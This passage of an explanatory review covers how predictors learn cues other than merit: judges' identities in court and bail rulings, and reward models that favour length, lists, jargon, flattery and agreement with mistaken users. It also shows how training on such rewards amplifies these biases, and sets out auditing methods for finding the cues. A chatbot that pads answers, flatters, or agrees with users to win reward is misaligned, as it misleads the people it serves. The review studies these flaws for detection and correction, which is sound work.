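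The 13 judges also worked in different cities, where customs, lawyers and families may differ. A fairer test would train one model on all the judges, keep each family entirely in the training set or the test set, and measure how much adding the judge's pseudonym improves the predictions, ideally among judges of the same court.

Because Llama extracted the features from finished judgments, they might contain traces of the outcome. Zambrano checked the extracted outcomes against 500 rulings labelled by hand, but not the other features. The features most likely to reveal the outcome are assessments, such as whether a father is a fit parent, because a court may state them more firmly once it has decided. But removing all the features about behaviour made almost no difference to the general model, so leakage through them was probably small. Removing the requests and the child's wishes lowered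 its score from 0.79 to 0.61. Both exist before the ruling, and French courts are not allowed to go beyond what the parties ask for. The general model thus relied largely on the case itself, and the judge seems to matter as a correction to what the case predicts.

### Nine justices, one case

All nine US Supreme Court justices usually vote on every case, so when they disagree, the reason can't be that they heard different cases. Their disagreements show that the individual justice matters, even without random assignment of cases.

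*Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2014) forecasts each justice's vote and takes the majority as the forecast for the case. Its model uses more than 90 variables. Some describe the justice, such as the party of the appointing president and the year of birth. Others track how the justice has voted so far, overall and by issue, type of party and lower court. For each case from 1953 to 2013, the model was trained only on earlier cases.

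The model correctly predicted 69.7% of 7,700 cases and 70.9% of nearly 69,000 votes. The court reversed the lower court in 5,077 of those cases, so always predicting a reversal would have been right for 65.9% of cases and 62.9% of votes. The model improved on that by about four points for cases and eight for votes, which makes sense if much of what it learned concerned differences between justices. It correctly predicted only 29% of the cases in which the court upheld the lower court.

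Variables about individual justices' past voting carried 14% of the model's weight. Variables about differences, such as how far a justice stood from the rest of the court, carried 23%, as did facts about the case. Katz and colleagues warn that many of the variables overlap, so these shares are only a rough guide to what the model used.

One variable is the month of the decision, which nobody knows for certain until the court rules. Katz and colleagues defend it by explaining that the model makes a new forecast every day. On the last day before the ruling, the month of decision is the current month, which a human forecaster would also know. This is a fair defense of forecasts made that late, but the published accuracy doesn't apply to the forecast a client needs months earlier, right after the hearing. The effect was probably small, since the variable had only 1.3% of the weight.

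The newer model in *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) leaves out the decision date as "a kind of leakage", because a divided court may take longer to decide. It starts from a language model and learns from about a thousand decisions since 2010, using the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the oral argument transcript. Its forecast is final when the argument ends. In the term that began in October 2024, it correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases, compared with 80% of votes and 76% of cases for a website that collects human forecasts.

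A model can do better on cases than on votes because a wrong vote often leaves the majority unchanged. With 50 to 60 cases in a term, the model's six-point lead over the human crowd amounts to about three cases, and Stiglitz advises caution about it. The crowd predicted roughly 30 more votes correctly than the model, so people were apparently still better at predicting individual justices.

According to Stiglitz, the model learned, for example, that Justice Jackson may be sympathetic to criminal defendants and Justice Gorsuch to claims about states' rights. It also learned that Justice Thomas, who says little in court, tends to vote for reversal when Justice Sotomayor criticises the side defending the lower court's ruling. In patterns like these, the justice's name helps prediction only when combined with the facts of the case or what happened at the hearing. Comparison with a second model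 trained without the transcripts showed that they helped a great deal in predicting the votes of Jackson and Sotomayor, but hardly at all for Alito, Thomas and Barrett. A justice whose questions don't help predict their vote may still be listening to the argument.

Stiglitz also takes a more favourable view of predictability than Dunn and colleagues do. Predictable rulings may mean that the law in that area gives people clear guidance, while unpredictable ones may mean that judges are using their discretion. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the law is clear or the judges are inattentive, because both make verdicts predictable. We also have to know what information the model needs to predict them. The model was right in 90% of the cases decided in June, which are often the most controversial, and Stiglitz thinks this is because they tend to divide the justices along ideological and other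 familiar lines. Somebody who knows the justices can easily forecast such rulings even if the law isn't especially clear.

### Do magistrates follow rules of their own?

A judge can be consistent and still decide differently from a colleague. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After a short hearing, the magistrate recommends either a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, or cash bail. The magistrates recommended a personal bond in 17.5% of the cases.

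The team fitted small decision trees to each magistrate's rulings, with at most five levels of questions about things like age, pending cases and earlier warrants. They report that such a tree can account for at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. But they had first removed every decision that none of the good trees for that magistrate could predict, which was between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. Removing errors raises accuracy automatically. For example, a tree that is right about 70 cases in 100 would be right about 93% of those left after 25 of its 30 errors were removed. Before the removal, the best trees' accuracy ranged from 60% to 99%, and always predicting cash bail would have been right 82.5% of the time overall. These results weaken the claim that most magistrates follow a simple formula.

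Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records and charge documents for a sample of the decisions that had been set aside. They traced every one in the sample to an error in the data, to charges outside the county, or to a detail that the magistrate had mentioned and the database lacked. In these cases, at least, an unpredictable ruling often meant that the magistrate had information the model didn't.

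The evidence that magistrates differ from one another is stronger. Trees fitted to one magistrate did much worse on other magistrates' cases. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the rules for two of the magistrates gave opposite answers 94% of the time. When the team matched similar cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way on 76% of them, while different magistrates agreed on only about 55%.

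Manchanda and colleagues call 55% agreement between magistrates close to random guessing. But in the full data, two magistrates who each granted personal bonds at random in 17.5% of cases would agree about 71% of the time. The matched cases must therefore have had a more even mix of outcomes, so neither the 55% nor the rate at which magistrates agreed with themselves should be applied to the whole court. The 21-point gap between those two rates is more informative. Two defendants with the same age, charges and warrants may still differ in ways that came up only at the hearing, but those differences would also reduce a magistrate's agreement with himself. They could produce the gap only if some magistrates regularly received different kinds of defendants, for instance because they worked the night shift.

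## What do reward models learn from human choices besides quality?

People choose between two chatbot answers after both are written, so neither answer can contain wording added after the verdict. A reward model can still predict the choices for reasons other than quality. In some datasets, people choose longer, better formatted or more agreeable answers slightly more often, and answers from some AI systems win far more often than answers from others.

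### How a skew becomes a bonus

Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points to an answer's score for every 100 tokens. If two answers are equally good but one is 200 tokens longer, the longer one scores 0.8 points higher. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the longer answer a 1/(1 + exp(-0.8)) ≈ 0.69 probability of being preferred.

Training would settle on this bonus if people chose the longer answer in 69% of such pairs. A model that ignored length would give each answer a 50% chance, for an average penalty of 0.693. The bonus lowers the average to 0.619. A bonus twice as large would raise it to 0.680, because the model would be too confident in the longer answer, which people rejected in 31% of pairs. If people chose the longer answer only 55% of the time, the best bonus would shrink to about 0.1 points per 100 tokens.

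On pairs like these, the model reproduces people's leaning without exaggerating it. It can start to exaggerate when a cue stands in for something harder to measure. People may choose longer answers because these tend to cover more of the question. If the model can measure length more easily than coverage, it will reward length as if it were coverage, and may then favour an answer padded with repetition that people would reject. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points to a related weakness, which is that the gap between two scores may widen because of a difference unrelated to the prompt.

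### Biases in current reward models

The two best-known findings date from 2023. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues) found that reward scores correlated strongly with text length. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues) found that reward models often preferred answers that agreed with the user over correct ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such biases persist in five reward models. Four were recent, including the one that led a public ranking at the time, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

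To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school maths problems, because a solution can grow much longer and stay correct. Each reward model compared a wrong solution (184 words on average) with either a concise correct one (171 words) or a verbose correct one (477 words). The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones when the lengths were similar, but it usually picked the correct solution when that was the verbose one. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a wrong solution to a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect.

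The verbose solutions came from a fairly small language model instructed to expand the concise ones, so they may have been worse in other ways too. When the reward models ranked 64 answers to the same open-ended prompt, which is closer to ordinary use, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10. The top-ranked model's correlation was 0.27 across answers to many different prompts, but that figure also reflects which prompts call for long answers.

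All five models penalised hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some of the answers to factual and reasoning questions. A reader might reasonably prefer a correct answer without those words, but when both answers are wrong, the hedged one is less misleading. Every model scored the unhedged wrong answer higher. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%, so the hedge sometimes outweighed correctness.

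The sycophancy test used only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. Fein and colleagues then added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the model gave that answer the highest score.

| Reward model | Agrees with a mistaken user | Agrees with a correct user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
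| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The AllenAI model looks plainly deferential because it almost always agreed with the user when the user was right and did so more than half the time when the user was wrong. Deference can't explain why the DeBERTa model switched away from the right answer in 40% of cases where the user had just endorsed it, so the longer prompt must have disrupted its scoring in some other way. That disruption may also account for part of its 63.3%.

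Formatting and detail can also outweigh substance. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models by the standard method and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies how attractively each answer is presented. On the easy pairs, where presentation favours the better answer, the smaller model was right 91% of the time and the larger 90%. On the hard pairs, where presentation favours the worse answer, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 41%, which is below chance, and the larger model's to 50%. A model that ignored presentation would do equally well on both. The benchmark's designers made the hard pairs difficult on purpose, and the drop would be smaller wherever good answers also tend to be well presented.

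### Do people have the same biases?

Testing a reward model alone can't show whether it learned a bias from people or added one of its own, so people have to judge the same pairs of answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human and model judgments for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. The model then rewrote the result without the feature, so that both versions carried the marks of machine rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the same large preference collection, judged the same pairs.

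On average, having more of an exaggerated feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (-0.12) and positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36). These correlations differed greatly between features.

Reward models seem to have inherited a bias toward lists. They chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, about the same rate as people. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A company that considers lists overused would have to correct for its annotators' taste, because the reward model has learned it accurately.

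In the training sample, an answer with jargon beat one without it only 54.4% of the time. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose jargon far more often than people did and disagreed with the human majority in more than half the pairs. They did the same with vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models turn slight imbalances in the data into strong preferences. A model that uses jargon as a sign of expertise would also behave this way. The two often go together in ordinary answers, but the rewriting added jargon without expertise.

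Models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of judgments in this experiment, but that figure can overstate their bias. If people split evenly on a feature, even an unbiased judge could disagree with the majority half the time. On flattery, for example, the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs but chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. The gap between how often models and people choose the exaggerated version is a better measure of added bias. Across the five features, it averaged 20.5 percentage points for the reward models.

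General-purpose language models that developers use as judges did worse on flattery. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the experiment does not show where they acquired the preference.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a human choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the labels in the training collection as human, but the collection combines several datasets, including OffsetBias, which was designed to counter biases in automatic judges. The 65.5% for lists may therefore differ from the figure for unmodified human votes. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in a well-known set of human choices from Anthropic, the chosen answers are only slightly longer, and length, sentiment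 and politeness each have limited influence.

Some human biases can't pass into a standard reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, without information about their order, so this bias only adds noise to its labels. A judge that reads both answers together can learn it. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained such a judge on pairs in a single order, in a collection where one position won 1,000 times and the other 625. The judge scored 79.7 out of 100 with the pairs in one order and 30.9 in the other. Training and testing on both orders prevented this.

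### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

A partial-input baseline tests whether a reward model can still pick the better answer when the question is hidden. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran this test on reward models for mathematics, which learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect instead of from people's preferences. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model selected one. Average accuracy over four sets of problems was 64.4% without selection and 66.5% with it. When the problem was hidden from the reward model, accuracy was 66.1%, so about four-fifths of the gain remained.

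Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models assess whether a solution is internally consistent more than whether it solves the problem. But a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and names the quantity to be found, so a careful reader who sees only the solution could often reconstruct the question and find the mistake. The models also responded to the question when it was included. Changing its numbers, or pairing the solution with a different problem, altered the scores more than removing the question did. High accuracy without the question is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut in mathematics than it would be in travel advice, where how good an answer is depends on who is asking.

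*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies human preferences by measuring only how well an answer fits its prompt. It trains a small network to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer alone, with a smaller error meaning a better fit. On 300 pairs about everyday requests, mathematics and safety, this measure distinguished a preferred answer from a restyled version of itself with up to 87.7% accuracy, but distinguished it from the rejected answer only about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

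The result suggests that being on topic rarely decides between two answers in a preference collection, because usually both are on topic. It doesn't mean that people ignore the question. A correct and an incorrect solution to the same equation are equally on topic, so the measure can't distinguish them. Lu and colleagues point out that in the safety pairs, a refusal may be the right response to a dangerous request and still look off-topic.

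*Poolwise* (2026) scored responses with their own prompt, with another response's prompt and with a generic prompt. The match between a response and its own prompt had the largest effect on the score, 4 to 18 times that of the response itself. So reward models do take the prompt into account. But both responses in a preference pair share the same prompt, so most of this effect probably cancels out when the model compares them. Much smaller effects, such as a bonus for length, can then decide which response scores higher.

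The same study found that predictors using only the response's text, without the prompt, explained between 7% and 35% of the variation in rewards. Not all of that is a shortcut, because some qualities are good or bad almost regardless of the question. For example, people in Anthropic's data were more likely to reject toxic answers, and a reward model can recognise an insult without seeing the question.

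### Recognising who wrote the answer

In preference data, the name of the system that produced an answer can help predict which answer people choose, just as the judge's name can help predict the outcome of an asylum case. Many collections contain answers from several systems of unequal quality. If one system usually wins, a reward model that recognises its answers can predict most choices without assessing how good each answer is.

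*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this for AI-generated video. In one collection, the weakest video generator won 16.8% of its comparisons and the strongest won 80.9%. The researchers built a predictor that received only the names of the two generators and picked whichever had beaten the other more often in the rest of the data. They compared it with nine reward models, including VideoReward. The table shows accuracy in percent.

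| Collection | Generators | Names only | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 77.5 |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 80.8 |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2 | 50.6 | 66.2 |

A predictor with no access to the videos beat VideoReward on all three collections, and GenAI-Bench was the only one on which any reward model clearly beat the predictor. This limits what a high score on these collections can prove, but it doesn't prove that the reward models recognise generators, since a model that judged each video on its merits would also favour the better generators. The best evidence that reward models miss something comes from pairs in which both videos have the same origin. When Li and colleagues cut each video into six segments and shuffled them, people always preferred the original, but the best reward model did so only 60.8% of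 the time. Scores on the published collections did not predict which models would detect the shuffling.

Li and colleagues also argue that VideoReward carried over a ranking of generators from its training data. On VBench-2.0, it overrated the two generators that had appeared in that data and underrated the two that hadn't. They note that such a pattern would occur by chance one time in eight. VideoReward's low accuracy could also explain part of this pattern. It was right only 50.6% of the time on this collection, and a judge that chooses almost at random pushes every generator's win rate towards 50%. The two largest errors were in that direction, raising CogVideo's win rate from 28.1% to 40.9% and lowering Sora's from 61.9% to 47.9%.

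#### Style as a signature

A reward model doesn't normally receive the author's name, so it would have to infer it. Yang and colleagues found that this can be very easy. They studied a dataset in which people watched a video clip and chose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. Each pair of descriptions came from two of seven AI systems. A simple word-counting classifier identified which system wrote a description with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

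The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. A predictor that knew only the lengths of the two descriptions and which systems wrote them scored 65.8 out of 100. A seven-billion-parameter language model judge trained on the descriptions' text scored 66.5, and one that also received the video and sound scored 66.8. System names contributed much more than length, which scored 56.1 alone. When the two descriptions were similar in length, the judge with video scored 65.3 and the one without scored 65.6. Checking a description of a face requires seeing the face, so the judges' accuracy can't have come from checking.

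Yang and colleagues put more weight on 552 pairs in which people had chosen the system that usually loses. The trained judges chose the usual winner in 63–80% of them. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it may seem, because the researchers selected these pairs by their labels. Some labels were probably mistakes, since only one person labeled each pair. Mistaken choices of the worse description would be concentrated in this group, and in those cases an excellent judge would also choose the usual winner.

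A language model that had no access to the labels helps to separate style from identity. It scored 64.3 and picked the usual winner in 64% of the same 552 pairs. Since it couldn't have learned from this collection which systems tend to win, it must have favoured something in the winners' writing that people also liked, whether a manner of writing or real accuracy visible in the text. A trained judge could therefore favour a system's answers without having learned to associate a signature with winning.

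For ordinary text, the known effects of authorship are weaker. Fein and colleagues tested whether rewards rise when an answer resembles the writing of a particular language model. For 4,800 answers, they correlated the reward with the probability that each of ten language models assigned to the answer, relative to the other nine. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, or roughly 1% of the variation in rankings, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 (4–16%) for individual language models. Some of these correlations could reflect quality, since a style may be typical of a model that writes good answers.

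Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models tended to rate answers from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models did. The effect remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data, which makes it harder to attribute to the data. Differences in answer quality can't explain it either, because the comparison is between reward models rating the same answers. So at least one preference comes from the base model, and cleaner human choices would not necessarily remove it.

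Style affects public rankings of chatbots as well as reward models. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between two answers without seeing which system wrote them, but formatting and length remain visible. An analyst can adjust for these by giving each system a score s and adding a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(s(A) - s(B) + b × d)))

Here d is the difference in length or formatting between the two answers, and b measures how strongly the votes follow it. The scores then compare systems as if their answers had the same style. The site's operators published a similar analysis, *Does style matter?*, in 2024. The adjustment can't separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of what the extra length contained. If good systems write longer answers because they have more to say, the adjustment will give them lower scores than they deserve.

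### Why a slight skew grows in use

Even a small bonus for length can do a lot of damage once a developer trains a chatbot to raise its score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known formula for where such training ends up if it runs to completion:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, so a small β lets it move further. For two answers to the same prompt, the formula multiplies the original odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards.

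In the earlier example, people choose the longer of two equally good answers 69% of the time, and the reward gap is 0.8. The table shows how often the chatbot writes the longer answer after training if it was equally likely to write either one before. It also includes the case where people choose the longer answer only 55% of the time.

| β | People choose longer: 69% | People choose longer: 55% |
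|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 88% |

When β is 1, the chatbot's preference matches people's. At any smaller value, the chatbot exaggerates that preference, even though the reward model has measured it perfectly. A mild preference for longer answers can produce a chatbot that writes almost nothing else. This also amplifies good qualities, which is why the method works at all, but the formula applies equally to useful and useless differences in reward.

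A real chatbot can also write answers much longer than either of these two. If the bonus continues at 0.4 points per 100 tokens and a correct answer scores one point more than an incorrect one, 250 tokens of padding cancel the advantage of being correct. The training data may contain few answers that long, and therefore little evidence of whether people would still prefer them. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a gap between measurement and optimisation, in which developers check the reward model on one set of answers but training leads the chatbot to produce another.

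Two reward models that agree on every pair of answers can produce chatbots that behave quite differently, and benchmark accuracy does little to reveal this. Doubling every reward doesn't change the order of any two answers, so accuracy stays the same, but it has the same effect on the chatbot as halving β. In the table's first column, lowering β from 0.5 to slightly under 0.25 changes the figure from 83% to 98%.

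The formula describes an endpoint that actual training may not reach, so a bias that shows up clearly in paired tests need not dominate a trained model's behaviour within a normal run. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama chatbot for 600 steps with β at 0.02, using the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model, which had penalised hedging in the tests by Fein and colleagues. Despite this bias, the chatbot's expressed confidence stayed at its starting level under the plain reward, as did its factual accuracy.

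Developers can also use a reward model without training on it, by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This pushes answers less strongly toward what the reward model favors, because the choice is limited to answers the chatbot already tends to give. If scores and lengths roughly follow bell curves, the highest-scoring of 64 answers scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Fein and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.10 between score and length, so that answer's length would differ from the average by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which few readers would notice in a single answer.

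## How can one find out which cues a predictor uses?

Researchers found most of the cues described so far because they already had an idea of what to look for. A specialist in Strasbourg law could see how the court's two kinds of document differ, and anyone can count the words in a chatbot's answer. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar predictor starts without such an idea. The sensible order is to start with the easy tests, which need only the data, then edit the suspected cues, and finally search for cues nobody has suspected.

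### Dating the inputs

The auditor fixes the moment of prediction, then checks when each field's value last changed. A field fails if its value changed after that moment. A text made from other texts is dated by its most recent source, so GPT-4's summaries of tribunal judgments would fail, because the judgments were written after the moment of prediction.

If a field was changed after the verdict, that is reason enough not to call the score a forecast. It doesn't prove a leak, since a clerk may only have corrected a spelling. If the field was last changed before the verdict, it can't have leaked the label, but the date doesn't rule out construction artefacts or extraneous influences.

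### Models that get only part of the input

The partial-input baseline became well known through research on natural language inference. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For SNLI, a large dataset, crowd workers saw a premise taken from an image caption and wrote a hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier was right 67% of the time, about twice as often as guessing, even though the correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise.

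The workers' writing habits had revealed the labels. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote a contradiction by saying she is "not" taking money for them. Neutral hypotheses often added a purpose, such as providing for her family. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in hypotheses written by language models. A classifier trained on one language model's examples did better on other language models' examples than on those written by people.

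*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) recommends running a partial-input baseline by removing the rest of the input from both the training and test data and training a new model from scratch. Hiding half the input from the finished model would be quicker, but that model might fail only because the input looks unfamiliar. For verdicts, the obvious partial inputs to test are the type of claim without the facts, the judge's name without the case, and the answer without the question.

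Some useful baselines use very little of the input. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined tests in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's run and names the step that went wrong. The labels in their main example came from errors that the test's makers had inserted, not from human verdicts, but the audit would work the same way for either. As a side effect of inserting the errors, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs. A baseline that picked the last step with any reasoning was therefore correct 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which read the whole log.

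#### What a high score proves

When a predictor sees only part of the input, a high score proves that this part contains information about the label. That information may be legitimate, as when a worked solution lets a careful reader reconstruct the maths problem. The score does not prove that a model given the full input uses the same information.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this second point. They rewrote the premises of 300 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a word-counting model had labelled correctly, so that a different label became correct. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer and been wrong nearly every time. The full model, a version of the language model RoBERTa, was right on 73% of the rewritten examples on average. It had evidently learned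 to use the premise, even though it could have done fairly well on its training data without it.

However, the title's "but they don't" is too strong. When the edit changed the correct label from neutral to implied, accuracy was only 42%. The model had also scored 91% on ordinary test examples, so the hypothesis may still have led the model to some wrong answers. Disputed labels could account for part of the difference, because a second annotator who saw neither the old label nor the intended one didn't always agree with the first.

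*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automated the idea by swapping in a premise from an unrelated example, which should make the answer neutral. Across ten datasets, it found that reliance on partial input depended mainly on the data. With more worked examples, GPT-3 became less sensitive to the swap, while its ordinary accuracy rose. The swap takes little effort, but a model can pass the test for a bad reason. A model that labels a pair "implied" whenever the two sentences share many words would also change its answer, because unrelated sentences share few.

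#### What a low score proves

Feng and colleagues show that a low score from a partial-input baseline doesn't rule out cues in the data. They hide the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. A with B means "implied", A with F means "contradiction", A with D means "neutral", and the other code words work similarly. A model that sees only one sentence can't infer the label, so both partial-input baselines score at chance, but a model that sees both sentences can be right every time without understanding either.

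Real data contain weaker versions of this. In SNLI, a hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which Feng and colleagues describe as solving 15% of the remaining "hard" examples. A person can rarely judge from one noun, such as "camera", whether a boy is crying. Court data could easily hide such cues too. For example, if a judge is strict only with applicants from certain countries, baselines that use only the judge or only the nationality could both score poorly.

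A more informative number is the full model's accuracy on the cases that the baseline gets wrong, which Xu and Gao call residual accuracy. In another of their tests, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only one turn of the log at a time were each right on 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of these were the same. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier missed, so it must have been using something that the classifier didn't, though not necessarily the merits.

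### Changing one cue at a time

A counterfactual edit tests the finished model directly. The auditor changes one cue, leaves the merits as they were and runs the model again. For a reward model, Liu and colleagues, in their work on DynaCF, edit only the chosen answer and compare its lead over the rejected answer before the edit (m) and after it (m′):

- margin shift = |m − m′|
- flip = 1 if m′ < 0, otherwise 0

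If the chosen answer led by 0.8 points and trails by 0.2 after its bold headings are removed, the margin shift is 1.0 and the preference has flipped. An auditor needs both measures, because a lead that shrinks from 4 points to 1 doesn't flip but still indicates a strong dependence. The flip formula counts pairs in which the model already preferred the rejected answer before the edit, so an auditor should exclude those.

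Xu and Gao's audit shows that editing the input can reveal whether a model depends on a cue, which a baseline can't. They filled the empty fields after each error with plausible reasoning, so that the reasoning no longer stopped at the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Four smaller models that had trained on the test's labels, and had scored nearly 100%, lost between 31 and 99 points. A classifier that had no information about where the reasoning stopped lost 9 points, so the extra text alone probably explains only a small part of the larger losses. The other six models all had access to the same cue, but only the four trained on the labels depended on it heavily.

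However, at most 8.4% of those models' answers moved to the new last step. The rest of the wrong answers were at other steps after the error. Someone who counted only the answers that moved with the cue would have concluded that the models ignored it.

#### When an edit changes the merits

An edit can easily change more than the cue. Replacing "she" with "he" in a claim about dismissal during pregnancy also changes the substance of the claim, and turning a list into a paragraph may make the order of the steps less clear. If the prediction then changes, the change may be justified. Liu and colleagues limit this risk by using fixed substitution rules instead of free rewriting, discarding edits that differ too much from the original, and requiring that numbers in maths and code be preserved. They acknowledge that some edits may still alter useful content or leave the cue in place.

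The best way to check the merits of an edited text is to have someone judge it without knowing its original or intended label, as Srikanth and Rudinger did. A control edit also helps. When Xu and Gao paraphrased the faulty step, they also paraphrased the step before it to see whether paraphrasing itself made a difference.

Language models often change tone or vocabulary when they rewrite a text, and *RATE* (2024) corrects for this by rewriting the rewrite. Suppose a short answer scores 2.0, a lengthened version scores 2.6, and the lengthened version cut back to the original length scores 2.3. The apparent effect of length is 0.6 points, but comparing the two rewritten versions gives only 0.3. The other 0.3 came from the rewriting itself.

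Another safeguard is to edit answers in both directions. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate possible reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. They then added the suggested feature to the losing answer, which should raise its score, and removed it from the winning answer, which should lower it. A clumsy rewrite that lowers every score would pass only the second test. GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests only 35–38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Suggestions from smaller models trained on the results of such tests passed 38–48% of the time. Some failures must reflect poor edits, but a plausible explanation of why an answer won is weak evidence until it is tested.

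If the prediction changes and the checks hold, the model depends on something the edit removed. If it doesn't change, the cue may still matter, because other wording can carry the same information, as in the tribunal ablations. The edit may also have failed to remove the cue. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed when Xu and Gao paraphrased the faulty step, but their word-based classifier still found that step in 273 of 285 paraphrased logs. The paraphrases apparently kept most of the wording cue, so the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence about whether GPT-4.1 uses it.

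### Searching for cues that nobody suspected

All the tests so far require a suspected cue. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate both the search for one and the tests that follow. They developed the method on MNLI, another collection of premise–hypothesis pairs.

GPT-4o first reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word". It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs faulty rules. On MNLI this produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the checks and the removal of near-duplicates.

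The statistical stage counts how often each rule is true under each label. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce counts at least as uneven. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, and about 26 would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the method corrects for the number of tests. It also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5. For negation words the ratio was 2.86, meaning the odds of "contradiction" were 2.86 times as high with such a word in the hypothesis as without one. Each association must then hold in a separate 30% of the examples. The software ranks the remaining associations, merges overlapping ones and keeps the top ten.

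The steps so far do not involve the model under audit. The software now checks whether the model predicts a rule's usual label too often on examples where the rule is true but the correct label is different. The model did so for all ten rules. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Rerunning the rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told the original label. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

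The language model BERT used nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa used six. Removing a large word overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of "implied" by 11 to 15 points. RoBERTa hardly reacted to three word combinations that BERT relied on. Counting cues in the data would not have revealed this difference, because both models were trained on the same data.

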